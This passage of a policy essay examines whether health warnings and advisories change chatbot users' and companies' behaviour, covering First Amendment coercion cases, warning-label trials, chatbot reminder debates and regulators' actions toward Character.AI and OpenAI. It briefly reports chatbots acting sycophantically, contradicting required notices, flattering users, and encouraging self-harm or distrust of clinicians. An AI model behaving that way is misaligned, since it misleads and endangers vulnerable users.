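A month after *Vullo*, the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Surgeon General was a defendant. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Their evidence included Murthy's 2021 advisory on health misinformation, which asked platforms to do more to limit it. The Fifth Circuit had found that the White House and the Surgeon General's office probably coerced the platforms. The Supreme Court reversed by six to three without deciding when persuasion becomes coercion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the removal of their posts, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun to do so before much of the pressure. The dissenters thought at least one user had shown enough,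 and would have ruled the pressure unconstitutional.

Under the *Vullo* factors, a Surgeon General's advisory about chatbots is very unlikely to count as coercion, because the office has no power over the companies. Coercion is more likely to be found if a regulator or attorney general sends the same recommendations and mentions possible enforcement. But threatening to enforce a valid consumer protection law against a dangerous feature is ordinary law enforcement, like the FDA's demand that JUUL curb youth vaping. A threat meant to stop a chatbot from discussing a lawful subject, or to make it repeat an official view of its own risks, is much closer to what Rhode Island did to the booksellers.

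## Do warnings change what users of apps and chatbots do?

A state defending a compulsory warning in court will have a stronger case if it can show that the warning works. Researchers have tested for four effects: whether users notice a warning, meaning that they read it and think about it, and whether it changes their beliefs about the risk, their intentions (such as a plan to use an app less) or their behaviour.

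People can notice a warning without believing it, or believe it without changing what they do. Researchers can measure noticing, belief and intention with a questionnaire in a few minutes, but to measure behaviour they have to follow people for weeks or obtain records of what they did. There is therefore much more evidence about what people think of warnings than about what they do after seeing them. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 outcomes, including the intention to quit, but the researchers called for studies of smoking itself.

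### What picture warnings did to smokers

The most useful benchmark is a trial that followed smokers' behaviour. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to one of two kinds of label for four weeks. About half got a text warning and a picture of the damage smoking does, covering the top half of the front and back of the pack. The rest got one of the existing Surgeon General's warnings on the side. Each week the smokers brought in eight days' worth of cigarettes, and staff stuck the labels on.

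During the trial, 40% of the smokers with picture warnings tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

These figures are self-reported, and some smokers may have guessed the purpose of the study and given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The picture labels were also bigger and more prominent than the text ones, so the pictures themselves may not explain the whole difference. Since both groups had a warning, the trial shows how much a stronger warning adds but can't show how a warning compares with none.

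The pictures didn't change how likely smokers thought they were to be harmed. Both groups averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale. But smokers with picture warnings felt more fear, thought more about the warning and talked about it more, 1.8 times in the past week compared with 1.2 in the other group. A follow-up analysis of the same trial, which UNC's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior* summarizes, concluded that the pictures worked because they were upsetting and memorable, so a warning can apparently change behaviour without teaching people anything new.

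In a later, less encouraging trial, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*) sold 357 daily smokers in San Diego their cigarettes for three months in ordinary packs, blank packs or packs with graphic Australian warnings. The graphic packs made smokers think about quitting more often. But by the end, 5.5% of that group had stopped smoking for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of the ordinary-pack group, and both groups smoked about two fewer cigarettes a day. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, also showed no difference between the two groups.

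The two trials don't necessarily conflict. Strong and colleagues accepted only smokers who weren't ready to quit, the hardest group to persuade. Their trial was also too small to rule out an effect on quitting as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found. Together, the trials suggest that even a vivid warning on the product itself changes the behaviour of only a small minority.

A small effect can still matter across a whole country. Brewer and colleagues point to Tips from Former Smokers, a national advertising campaign that raised quit attempts by only 3.7 percentage points. That came to an estimated 1.64 million additional attempts and 220,000 people who quit. An advisory on its own lacks the campaign's budget, which was $54 million for three months of advertising, and doesn't appear on the product as a label does.

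### What repetition does to attention

People react less to a warning as they get used to it, which psychologists call habituation, so an experiment that shows a warning once may be misleading. *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* points out that a pack-a-day smoker could see the pack's warning 600 times in a month. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, describes a study of smokers in Australia, Canada and the UK in which the warnings lost some of their impact over time in all three countries. Switching between two sets of warnings didn't seem to prevent this, and the size of the warning may have mattered more than its type.

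The knowledge people get from a warning seems to last better than their emotional reaction to it. *Cross-sectional online survey of the impact of new tobacco health warnings* compared two rounds of a survey in Colombia. People in the second round who had seen the new warnings reported slightly weaker negative feelings than people in the first round (an average score of 38 against 41) and thought about the warnings less (27 against 31), but they knew more about the risks (76 against 73). Habituation therefore probably does more to weaken warnings that work by upsetting people than warnings that tell them a fact they didn't know.

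California's social media law would test whether on-screen warnings change what users do, if the courts let it take effect in January. According to Tech Policy Press' *State mandated social media warning labels open new front in battle*, the first warning of the day lasts at least 10 seconds unless the user clicks an X to close it. After three hours on an app, the warning repeats every hour, covering 75% of the screen for 30 seconds, and the user can't close it.

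A teenager who spent five hours a day on one app would see about four warnings a day, or 120 a month. But eighth and tenth graders average 3.5 hours a day across all social media, so most of them would probably see only the version they can close. App users are used to closing pop-ups, and this one might soon lose its effect.

### Pop-ups on social media

Anna Grummon, Thomas Robinson and colleagues at Stanford Medicine published an experiment on social media warnings in *JAMA Health Forum* on 4 September 2026. They surveyed 1,012 Americans aged 13 to 29, about half of them under 18, according to Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* (2026). Every participant saw 15 messages in random order, each shown as it would appear on Instagram.

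Thirteen of the messages were health warnings. The researchers used two on each of six topics: addiction, body image, sleep, depression and anxiety, general mental health, and the lack of proof that social media is safe for young people. One included the unqualified claim that "using social media causes sleep problems". The thirteenth was the text that California's law requires. The other two messages were a suggestion to take a break, like one that TikTok shows, and a reminder about seatbelts, which served as the control.

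The main question after each message was "How much does this message discourage you from wanting to use social media?" Participants answered immediately, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal), according to the trial's registration (reproduced on the website Syfrah, 2025). HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens young adults* (2026) reports that the break message and the health warnings scored 0.32 to 0.62 points higher than the seatbelt message. The health warnings scored 0.16 to 0.30 points higher than the break message, except the addiction warning, which scored only 0.07 higher.

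The experiment recorded how discouraging participants found each message, not how much they used social media or whether they planned to use it less. Almost any relevant warning should seem more discouraging than a message about seatbelts. The break message is a fairer comparison, and the health warnings scored higher than it by less than a tenth of the scale. Participants also saw all the messages in one sitting, which made it easy to work out what the researchers were comparing.

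| Outcome | Picture warnings on cigarettes, compared with text warnings | Health warnings on social media, compared with a seatbelt message |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Thought about the warning more (3.0 against 2.3 out of 5) | Not tested, since the survey put each message in front of them |
| Belief | No change in how likely they thought harm was | Said the message raised their awareness of harms more, by up to 0.63 points |
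| Intention | Slightly stronger plans to quit (2.7 against 2.5 out of 4) | Found the message more discouraging, by up to 0.62 points |
| Behaviour | 40% tried to quit, against 34% | Not measured |

The study is still useful for choosing a warning's wording. Warnings about mental health, depression and anxiety scored highest, and California's text did about as well as the rest despite being longer and more complicated. Teenagers and young adults responded similarly. Robinson said that participants consistently felt the warnings would reduce their use, and Grummon said more research was needed on how pop-ups change behaviour. Euronews' *Health warnings could reduce youths hours spent on social media* (2026) goes beyond the data in its title, since the data include nothing about hours.

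The gambling slogan "Take time to think" did better in a survey of intentions than in a roulette game, which is a reason to be careful with such ratings.

Testing behaviour on social media is harder than running a survey. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes one compromise, a mock platform where researchers can record what people click and share. But participants know they are in an experiment, and a mock platform can't reproduce the social life of a real one. Researchers also have to decide which behaviour to measure. Sanganeria's *Breaks from social media can improve youth mental health, study finds* reports on a study that tracked the phones of 373 people aged 18 to 24, of whom 295 chose to give up five platforms for a week. Their mental health improved, but their total screen time didn't necessarily fall. The study wasn't randomized and tested breaks, not warnings, but it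 suggests that a warning could reduce use of one app without reducing the total time people spend on their phones.

### The case against reminding users that a chatbot isn't human

Most chatbot notices tell people that they are talking to an AI without mentioning any harm. Experiments on AI-made images suggest that this kind of label does less than a warning. In the two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warnings on posts with misleading AI images generally made people less likely to believe the posts or say they would share them. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI told people how the image was made, but didn't necessarily make them less likely to engage with it.

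Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users a chatbot is not human could be worse than not reminding them. They were responding to the reminder laws in New York and California and to an American Psychological Association advisory that encourages developers to build in reminders.

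In an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo argues that the laws assume reminders that a chatbot isn't human will make users less dependent on it. But several studies have found that people who feel close to chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Knowing it may even strengthen the attachment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that people confide in a chatbot partly because they believe it won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. Confiding in someone or something tends to make people feel closer to it, so a reminder could encourage users to confide more and deepen the dependence it is supposed to prevent.

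The researchers also worry that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could distress them. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't a person, which the researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder probably won't trouble someone with friends much, but it may make someone who has nobody else feel lonelier. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a vulnerable person might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They point out that a young person who died by suicide had expressed a wish like this in a final message.

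The claim that users already know they are talking to an AI has good support. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo studied people's own accounts of using Replika, an app advertised as an AI companion. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that users formed long-term friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was an AI. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this "dual consciousness", in which people know that the chatbot can't care about them but still feel connected to it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found the same pattern in online discussions.

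Some chatbot users report feeling sad about talking to an AI. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who misses an AI boyfriend when offline but feels bad while chatting "because they're fake". One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad about venting to an AI because it felt like having no one else.

### Would reminders really do harm?

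None of this evidence shows what a reminder does. The Reddit user and the participant were already sad, and a notice does not appear as the cause in either account. The closest evidence comes from the Replika research, in which some users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved very differently from what they expected. But a companion that suddenly acts out of character is a much bigger shock than a scheduled notice that a user has seen before. The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) quotes a doctoral student who predicted, without having experienced it, that a reminder would make him "really feel miserable".

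In the smoking trials, picture warnings got more smokers to try quitting without changing their beliefs about the risk. This also weakens the argument that reminders can't work because users already know the facts in them. If a reminder works, it might work the same way, by bringing a known fact to mind at the right moment.

But the smoking trials also support the researchers' fear of harm. The pictures worked by upsetting people. An upset smoker loses little by putting the cigarette down, but an isolated user who puts the phone down may lose their only support. A reminder strong enough to change what isolated users do could therefore also hurt them.

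The 2026 review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* starts from a similar premise, that a single notice may not prevent attachment. It concludes that disclosure may need to be ongoing, come with limits on the interaction, and include reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt during those exchanges. A trial could test this by randomly varying when the reminder appears and measuring distress as well as time spent.

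Such a trial would be difficult to run. Laestadius said it would mean studying people in emotional crisis, which researchers can't easily recreate in a laboratory or get ethical approval for. Chatbot companies already hold the relevant data, and she would like them to share it with researchers and commit to publishing all the findings, not only those that suit them.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo object to mandatory periodic reminders, not to telling people the truth. Laestadius said that a chatbot should never lie about what it is and that companies shouldn't market one ambiguously. Both call for research on the wording and timing of reminders. They make a good case against assuming that reminders help, but a weaker case that reminders do harm.

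A reminder that a chatbot isn't human may also address the wrong problem. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and sorted the relationships they described into ten roles. Users who treated a companion as a romantic partner often showed signs of strong attachment, but signs of disruption to daily life were more common among those who used one as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%). The researchers inferred these signs from the text of posts, and people who post about their companions aren't typical users. Still, somebody who neglects friends because an AI coach takes up their evenings probably knows the coach isn't human, so a notice about time spent would fit that problem better.

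### Cautions inside a medical answer

A chatbot can also include a warning in its answer. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied such warnings in a randomized experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a public hospital in China. The researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment and compared them with patients of the same doctors who had no access.

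The chatbot attached cautions, such as side effects or the risks of self-medication, to 69.7% of its mentions of general medicines. The figure was 87.6% for antibiotics and 90.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. But the chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time.

Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Across everyone who was offered it, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. For the patients who used it, the estimated effects were a fall of 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of 16 points in tests.

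These changes in behaviour were large and consistent with the cautions. But the experiment randomized access to the chatbot, not the cautions, so it can't show how patients would have behaved if the same chatbot had discussed medicines without warnings. The chatbot's recommendations for tests are also advice, which may persuade people more easily than a disclaimer does.

The cautions also differ from a standard line telling people to consult a doctor because they concerned a particular medicine and reached patients just before a decision about it. The patients then took what they had learned to someone who could act on it. The effects occurred mostly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. In the months after the experiment, the fall in prescribing faded, but some of the increase in testing remained.

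The cautions may also have had drawbacks. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. The researchers couldn't tell whether access left patients better off overall, because patients may have needed some of the medicines they weren't prescribed.

### How a conversation differs from a cigarette pack

Every smoker sees the same warning on a cigarette pack, but a chatbot can discuss its own warning with each user. Suppose an app displays the required notice that the companion isn't human, and the user types that it hurts to read that. The chatbot might reply that what they have is real in its own way, which would undo the notice even though the company had shown it as required.

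A chatbot can do this without being designed to. According to *Technological folie à deux*, chatbots tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, and users typically underestimate this. Chatbots also tend to write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. A user who asks whether a warning applies to them may therefore get a confident, reassuring answer. If the warning comes from the app rather than the chatbot, the chatbot may have no record that the user saw it.

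Between notices, the conversation itself can also strengthen a user's attachment to a chatbot. In a three-week experiment described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a chatbot's disclosures about itself led participants to disclose more in return and to feel closer to it. A companion chatbot that talks about its own feelings for three hours probably influences users more than a one-sentence notice that interrupts it. A law that regulates only the notice leaves the rest of the conversation unregulated. The law could also require that the chatbot not contradict the notice when users ask about it.

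Companies can also change a chatbot's warnings without a new law. Audits cited by Chen and colleagues found that medical disclaimers vary between developers, increase with the urgency of the question and change in form over time. Developers have their own reasons for including them. The version of OpenAI's published model guidelines that applied during the experiment listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one objective. A trial of a chatbot's warnings may be out of date after the next model is released, whereas a cigarette trial from 2016 is still informative about cigarettes.

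Chatbots' adaptability could also make warnings better. Unlike a warning printed on a pack, a chatbot can explain a risk in terms the user understands, mention it when it is relevant and stop before the user tires of it. The hospital experiment suggests that specific cautions at the right moment may influence decisions. Such warnings would require a company that wanted them to work, or a regulator able to check that they did.

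### Who else could use a notice?

Even if a notice doesn't change what users do, it could inform the people around them. Picture warnings on cigarettes led smokers to talk more about the health risks and about quitting. A parent or doctor who knows about a risk can raise it with the user. The hospital experiment also suggests that information given to one person can change what a professional does.

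A notice inside a private chat is a poor way to reach parents or clinicians because only the user sees it, unlike the warning on a cigarette pack, which other people can see too. To inform a parent, the same text would have to appear in the app store, at sign-up or in a message to the parent's own account. Clinicians would need to know which products carry which warnings so that they could ask patients about them.

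Notices are also more useful when they contain something people don't know. Campos-Castillo points out that companion apps lack the legal confidentiality protections that apply to therapists. Many users who know that a chatbot isn't human may not have considered this, though it is directly relevant to what they choose to tell the chatbot.

A law that requires a company to display a notice at set times can also require it to record when it showed the notice and what the user did next. Those records would provide the evidence on behaviour that the Stanford survey couldn't.

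## Which warnings about AI have been issued, and what followed?

The Surgeon General's office has warned about chatbots only as part of its 2026 advisory on screens. By then, professional associations, foreign regulators and state attorneys general had issued warnings, and security agencies have since warned about attackers who use AI. Chatbot companies have added age limits, parental controls and crisis messages since late 2024. The dates of the warnings and the changes are public, so we can check which came first.

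### Psychologists and doctors

The American Psychological Association (APA) is a private professional body with no power over technology companies, but it uses the government's term, "health advisory", for its public warnings. It issued two about AI in 2025. The 3 June advisory was about adolescents. According to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025), the APA called AI's effects on them nuanced and complex. It wanted developers to put safeguards first, so that chatbots don't exploit or manipulate teenagers or weaken their ties to other people. In September its chief of psychology, Mitchell Prinstein, gave a Senate subcommittee recommendations in written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

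The American Psychological Association (APA) published its other advisory on 13 November, with a press release titled *Artificial intelligence, wellness apps alone cannot solve mental health crisis* (2025). The advisory covered people of all ages who turn to chatbots or wellness apps for emotional support. *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) has separate requests for each audience.

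| Audience | What the APA asked in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users | Don't replace a qualified professional with a chatbot; tell your clinician which tools you use; watch for over-reliance |
| Parents | Talk openly about chatbots; look out for withdrawal, changed sleep or mentions of an AI friend |
| Clinicians | Ask patients whether they use chatbots and agree on limits |
| Developers | Keep telling users that they are talking to an AI; prompt them to take breaks; limit the chatbot's memory; make it less human-like; detect and interrupt harmful conversations |
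| Policymakers | Ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals; close gaps in FDA oversight |

The APA accepted that some tools built for mental health may help people, but it considered the research on general-purpose chatbots too weak for strong conclusions. Its examples of chatbots encouraging self-harm, eating disorders and delusions show that such conversations happen, but not how common they are. The evidence had not improved much by August 2026, when Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

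A week after the November advisory, Stanford researchers and Common Sense Media warned teenagers not to use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support. They had spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, according to *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025).

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, addressed Congress instead of the companies. Henry reports in *AI chatbots and mental health* that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses in 2026. He asked for laws that would require chatbots to disclose that they are machines, bar them from diagnosing or treating mental illness, and require them to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a hotline. He also wanted a ban on advertising to minors in chatbots and limits on how long companies keep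 sensitive conversations. In June he repeated several of these requests in response to a new study, according to the healthcare research firm Advisory Board (2026).

These requests are hard to link to any law. A House subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots five days after the APA's November advisory, but House committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead, so the advisory can't have prompted it. In its briefing memo, the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2025) noted how little data existed on how many minors used chatbots and for how long. The states have done more than Congress, but California and New York had passed their first companion-chatbot laws before the November advisory came out. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends reintroducing chatbot legislation in that state to regulate design features rather than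 content.

### Advice from governments and health services

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, acted months before the APA. It issued an advisory on AI companions on 18 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia*. In eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said most of these chatbots were not designed with safety in mind and that children were not developmentally ready for the risks. Her office advised parents and teachers on how to protect children, and asked technology companies to build in safety from the start and obey Australian law.

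A later eSafety survey suggests that a warning about companion apps will miss most of the children it is meant for. Of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI companion or assistant, but only 8% had used a companion. Of those who had used either, 54% had done so for companion-type purposes, such as talking about their feelings or getting advice about what to do in a situation. Many of them must have been using an ordinary assistant like ChatGPT.

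India's government issued an "advisory" on AI in 2024 that was much closer to an order. On 1 March its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. It gave them 15 days to report back and warned of legal consequences. About a week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers with its answer when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Startup founders and investors objected to the advisory, and lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to demand permission. A minister said the advisory was meant only for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but still asked platforms to label unreliable models and mark synthetic media that could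 mislead people.

On 12 March 2024, between the two versions of the advisory, Google said it was restricting Gemini's answers about elections in India. The advisory may have led Google to act sooner, but in December 2023 the company had already announced similar limits for the US elections. In February 2026, almost two years after the advisory, India amended its binding rules for platforms to require labels on AI-generated media, which both versions had requested.

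In 2025, NHS England's mental health director, Claire Murdoch, warned patients, especially young people, not to rely on general-purpose chatbots for therapy. That July, a group of UK-based clinicians and researchers described chatbots as an emerging public health concern in the paper *Technological folie à deux*. Two of them had seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to be part of the problem, though they cautioned that such cases can't establish cause. They also pointed out that rules for medical software don't cover general-purpose chatbots, because nobody markets them as medical products.

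In March 2026, the World Health Organization published the conclusions of an expert workshop. According to *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the experts recommended treating the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, whether or not a product is meant for mental health. The WHO has not issued formal guidance on the subject.

The newest official document on chatbots and mental health is a short *Science & Tech Spotlight* released on 20 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress but can't give orders to companies. GAO reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and that the FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot for mental health care. It adds that some developers put in guardrails after their chatbots were linked to people harming themselves,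 and that experts doubt some of the guardrails work.

### Letters and orders from enforcers

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta policy had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Meta said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, so press questions had changed the policy before any official wrote to the company.

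Officials then moved quickly. *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by former federal officials Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, lists what followed over the next few weeks.

- **25 August.** Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, including Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that they would hold the companies accountable for their decisions on child safety but did not demand particular features.
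- **5 September.** The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI alone. They put it "on notice" of serious concerns about ChatGPT's safety.
- **11 September.** The FTC ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they tell parents.

In December 2025, a group of 42 attorneys general asked 13 AI companies to commit by mid-January to safeguards that included independent audits and clear warnings to users about harmful answers.

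### Warnings about attackers who use AI

Security agencies have warned about people who use AI to attack others, so they have addressed their requests to the potential victims, not to AI companies or their customers.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen an increase in attacks to match the surge in newly found software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

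That announcement came in an NCSC blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, addressed to organizations defending their systems. The agency blamed the rise largely on freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also reassured readers that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Established security practice therefore still works, but organizations that neglect it have less margin for error.

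The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The title is alarming, but Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a Trump administration executive order directs agencies to say "super intelligence" where they would once have said "artificial intelligence". Much of the alert concerns ARTEX, a tool for testing a network's defences that attackers have turned against real targets. The FBI asked organizations to take several steps:

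- Put fewer systems on the open internet.
- Set systems to cut off stolen credentials automatically, because AI-driven attacks move faster than human staff can respond.
- Replace permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones.
- Require human approval before an internal AI tool that reads outside emails or invoices can make a payment or change a record.

The FBI also published internet addresses that attackers had used. It advised organizations to check these before blocking them, because a harmless service may have since taken over an address.

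It's too early to know whether organizations have acted on either warning. But an organization running an exposed server has more reason to follow a security alert than a chatbot company has to follow a health advisory, because the organization itself suffers the harm if it does nothing. The FBI's instructions are also precise, so it's easier to check whether organizations have followed them than whether they have followed a request to make a chatbot seem less human.

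### What made Character.AI change?

Character.AI's changes fall close to lawsuits and regulators' actions. Neither of the two advisories that came before its biggest change produced a visible response.

| Date | Outside event | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over her son's death | Announces stricter limits for minors, a reminder after an hour's use and a recently added pop-up for users who mention suicide |
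| 9 to 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; Texas's attorney general opens an investigation | Announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| 18 February 2025 | eSafety advisory | No announced response |
| 25 March 2025 | | Starts weekly emails to parents about their children's use |
| 3 June 2025 | APA advisory on adolescents | No announced response |
| 11 to 16 September 2025 | FTC orders; three more families sue | |
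| 16 October 2025 | eSafety sends the company a legal notice | |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
| 13 November 2025 | APA advisory on chatbots and wellness apps | |

Character.AI began emailing parents five weeks after the eSafety advisory, but it had already promised parental controls in December, so the advisory didn't cause the emails. The company announced a separate model for teenagers three days after the Texas families sued. That is too little time to build one, so work on it must have started before the suit. The suit may have determined only when the company announced the model, though the company may also have expected to be sued.

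Closing open-ended chat to minors was a far bigger step, because it removed the main product from a group of keen users. Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chats might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked, along with feedback from safety experts and parents. The APA's advisory and Common Sense Media's April 2025 advice that nobody under 18 should use AI companions may have played a part, but the company named neither organization. The ban came five months after the APA's advisory but less than seven weeks after the FTC's order.

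Companies' stated reasons for changing their products are weak evidence of why they did so. A company facing several lawsuits over children's deaths has a legal motive not to say that the lawsuits prompted a change, since a jury might hear that as an admission. The order of events is better evidence, and it fits pressure from courts and regulators much better than it fits the advisories. But the order doesn't show how much of the change came from courts, from regulators, or from the press coverage of each new suit.

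The APA's concern about chatbots that pose as therapists had less effect. Since December 2024, Character.AI had been adding disclaimers to characters with names like "therapist" or "doctor". In January 2026, two months after the November advisory, two consumer groups tested five therapist characters on the platform. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026), several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice.

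### What made OpenAI change?

| Date | Outside event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | APA advisory on adolescents | No announced response |
| 4 August 2025 | Months of press reports about users with delusions | Adds reminders to take a break |
| 25 August 2025 | Letter from 44 attorneys general | |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue | Says parental controls are coming and admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
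| 2 September 2025 | | Promises the controls within a month |
| 5 and 11 September 2025 | Letter from California and Delaware; FTC order | |
| 16 September 2025 | Raine's father and Garcia testify to the Senate | Announces a system to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | Launches parental controls, with alerts to parents about signs of acute distress |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits; APA advisory on chatbots and wellness apps | |
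| December 2025 | | Adds principles for under-18s to its published model guidelines |
| January 2026 | | Begins estimating ages in ChatGPT |
| 6 August 2026 | | Announces that it is working with the APA |

The break reminders are the only change that came before all the lawsuits and letters in the table. OpenAI introduced them two months after the APA's June advisory but gave a different reason, saying that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependence. Reporters had been writing about such cases for months, and in April the company had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering.

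OpenAI announced parental controls on the day the Raines sued, citing recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises, and launched them five weeks later. The family's complaint had asked the court to order parental controls and age checks, and OpenAI introduced versions of both. The letter from the 44 attorneys general arrived a day before the suit, so it can have had little influence on the announcement, though it might have affected how fast OpenAI launched the controls.

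One way to look for an advisory's influence is to check whether a company did something that only the advisory had asked for. The APA's November requests to limit a chatbot's memory and make it seem less human are the best candidates for this test, since most other critics were asking for age checks and crisis features. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) lists break reminders, crisis hotlines, parental controls, alerts to parents and age prediction among the company's safeguards, but no limit on memory or reduction in human-like features. OpenAI would also lose the most by meeting those two requests, because many people value a chatbot that remembers them and talks like a person.

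The APA's clearest gain from its work on AI may be its partnership with OpenAI. The two plan to write guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, and to gather teenagers' views. OpenAI didn't mention either advisory in its announcement, but they presumably helped make the APA an organization worth consulting. The partnership could give psychologists more influence over ChatGPT than a public warning did. It also gives the APA something to lose if it criticizes OpenAI again, and the gambling industry's slogans show how an industry's involvement can soften a message. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it is paying the APA.

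### Why a letter from an enforcer is different

An attorney general's letter is no more binding than an advisory, but state attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, as Kentucky's did against Character Technologies in January 2026. A company's lawyers have to estimate how likely that is, whereas they know that the APA will never sue. A letter to a named company is also better evidence that the company was warned than a public warning is. After September 2025, OpenAI could hardly deny that officials had told it of their concerns about ChatGPT and young people.

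California and Delaware also had leverage over OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit and needed both states' attorneys general to accept its restructuring plan. In October 2025 they let the plan go ahead on conditions. In its agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. An advisory with the same wording as the September letter would not have had this leverage.

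An order to provide information is stronger again, though it doesn't require a company to change its product.

| Document | Who received it | What they had to do | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA and eSafety advisories | The public and the industry | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Attorneys general's letters | Named companies | Nothing | A lawsuit under existing state law |
| FTC orders | Seven companies | Answer the questions | Daily fines for not answering |
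| eSafety notices | Four companion services | Answer the questions | Fines for not answering |
| Australia's industry codes | Services that the codes cover, including chatbots | Keep sexual content from children and offer crisis help | Up to A$49.5 million for defying a direction to comply |

Such orders can take years to produce a report. For an earlier study of social media and streaming companies, the FTC issued orders in December 2020 and reported in September 2024. But the orders require the companies to put on record what they know about harm to children, so the companies can't easily claim later that they never looked into it.

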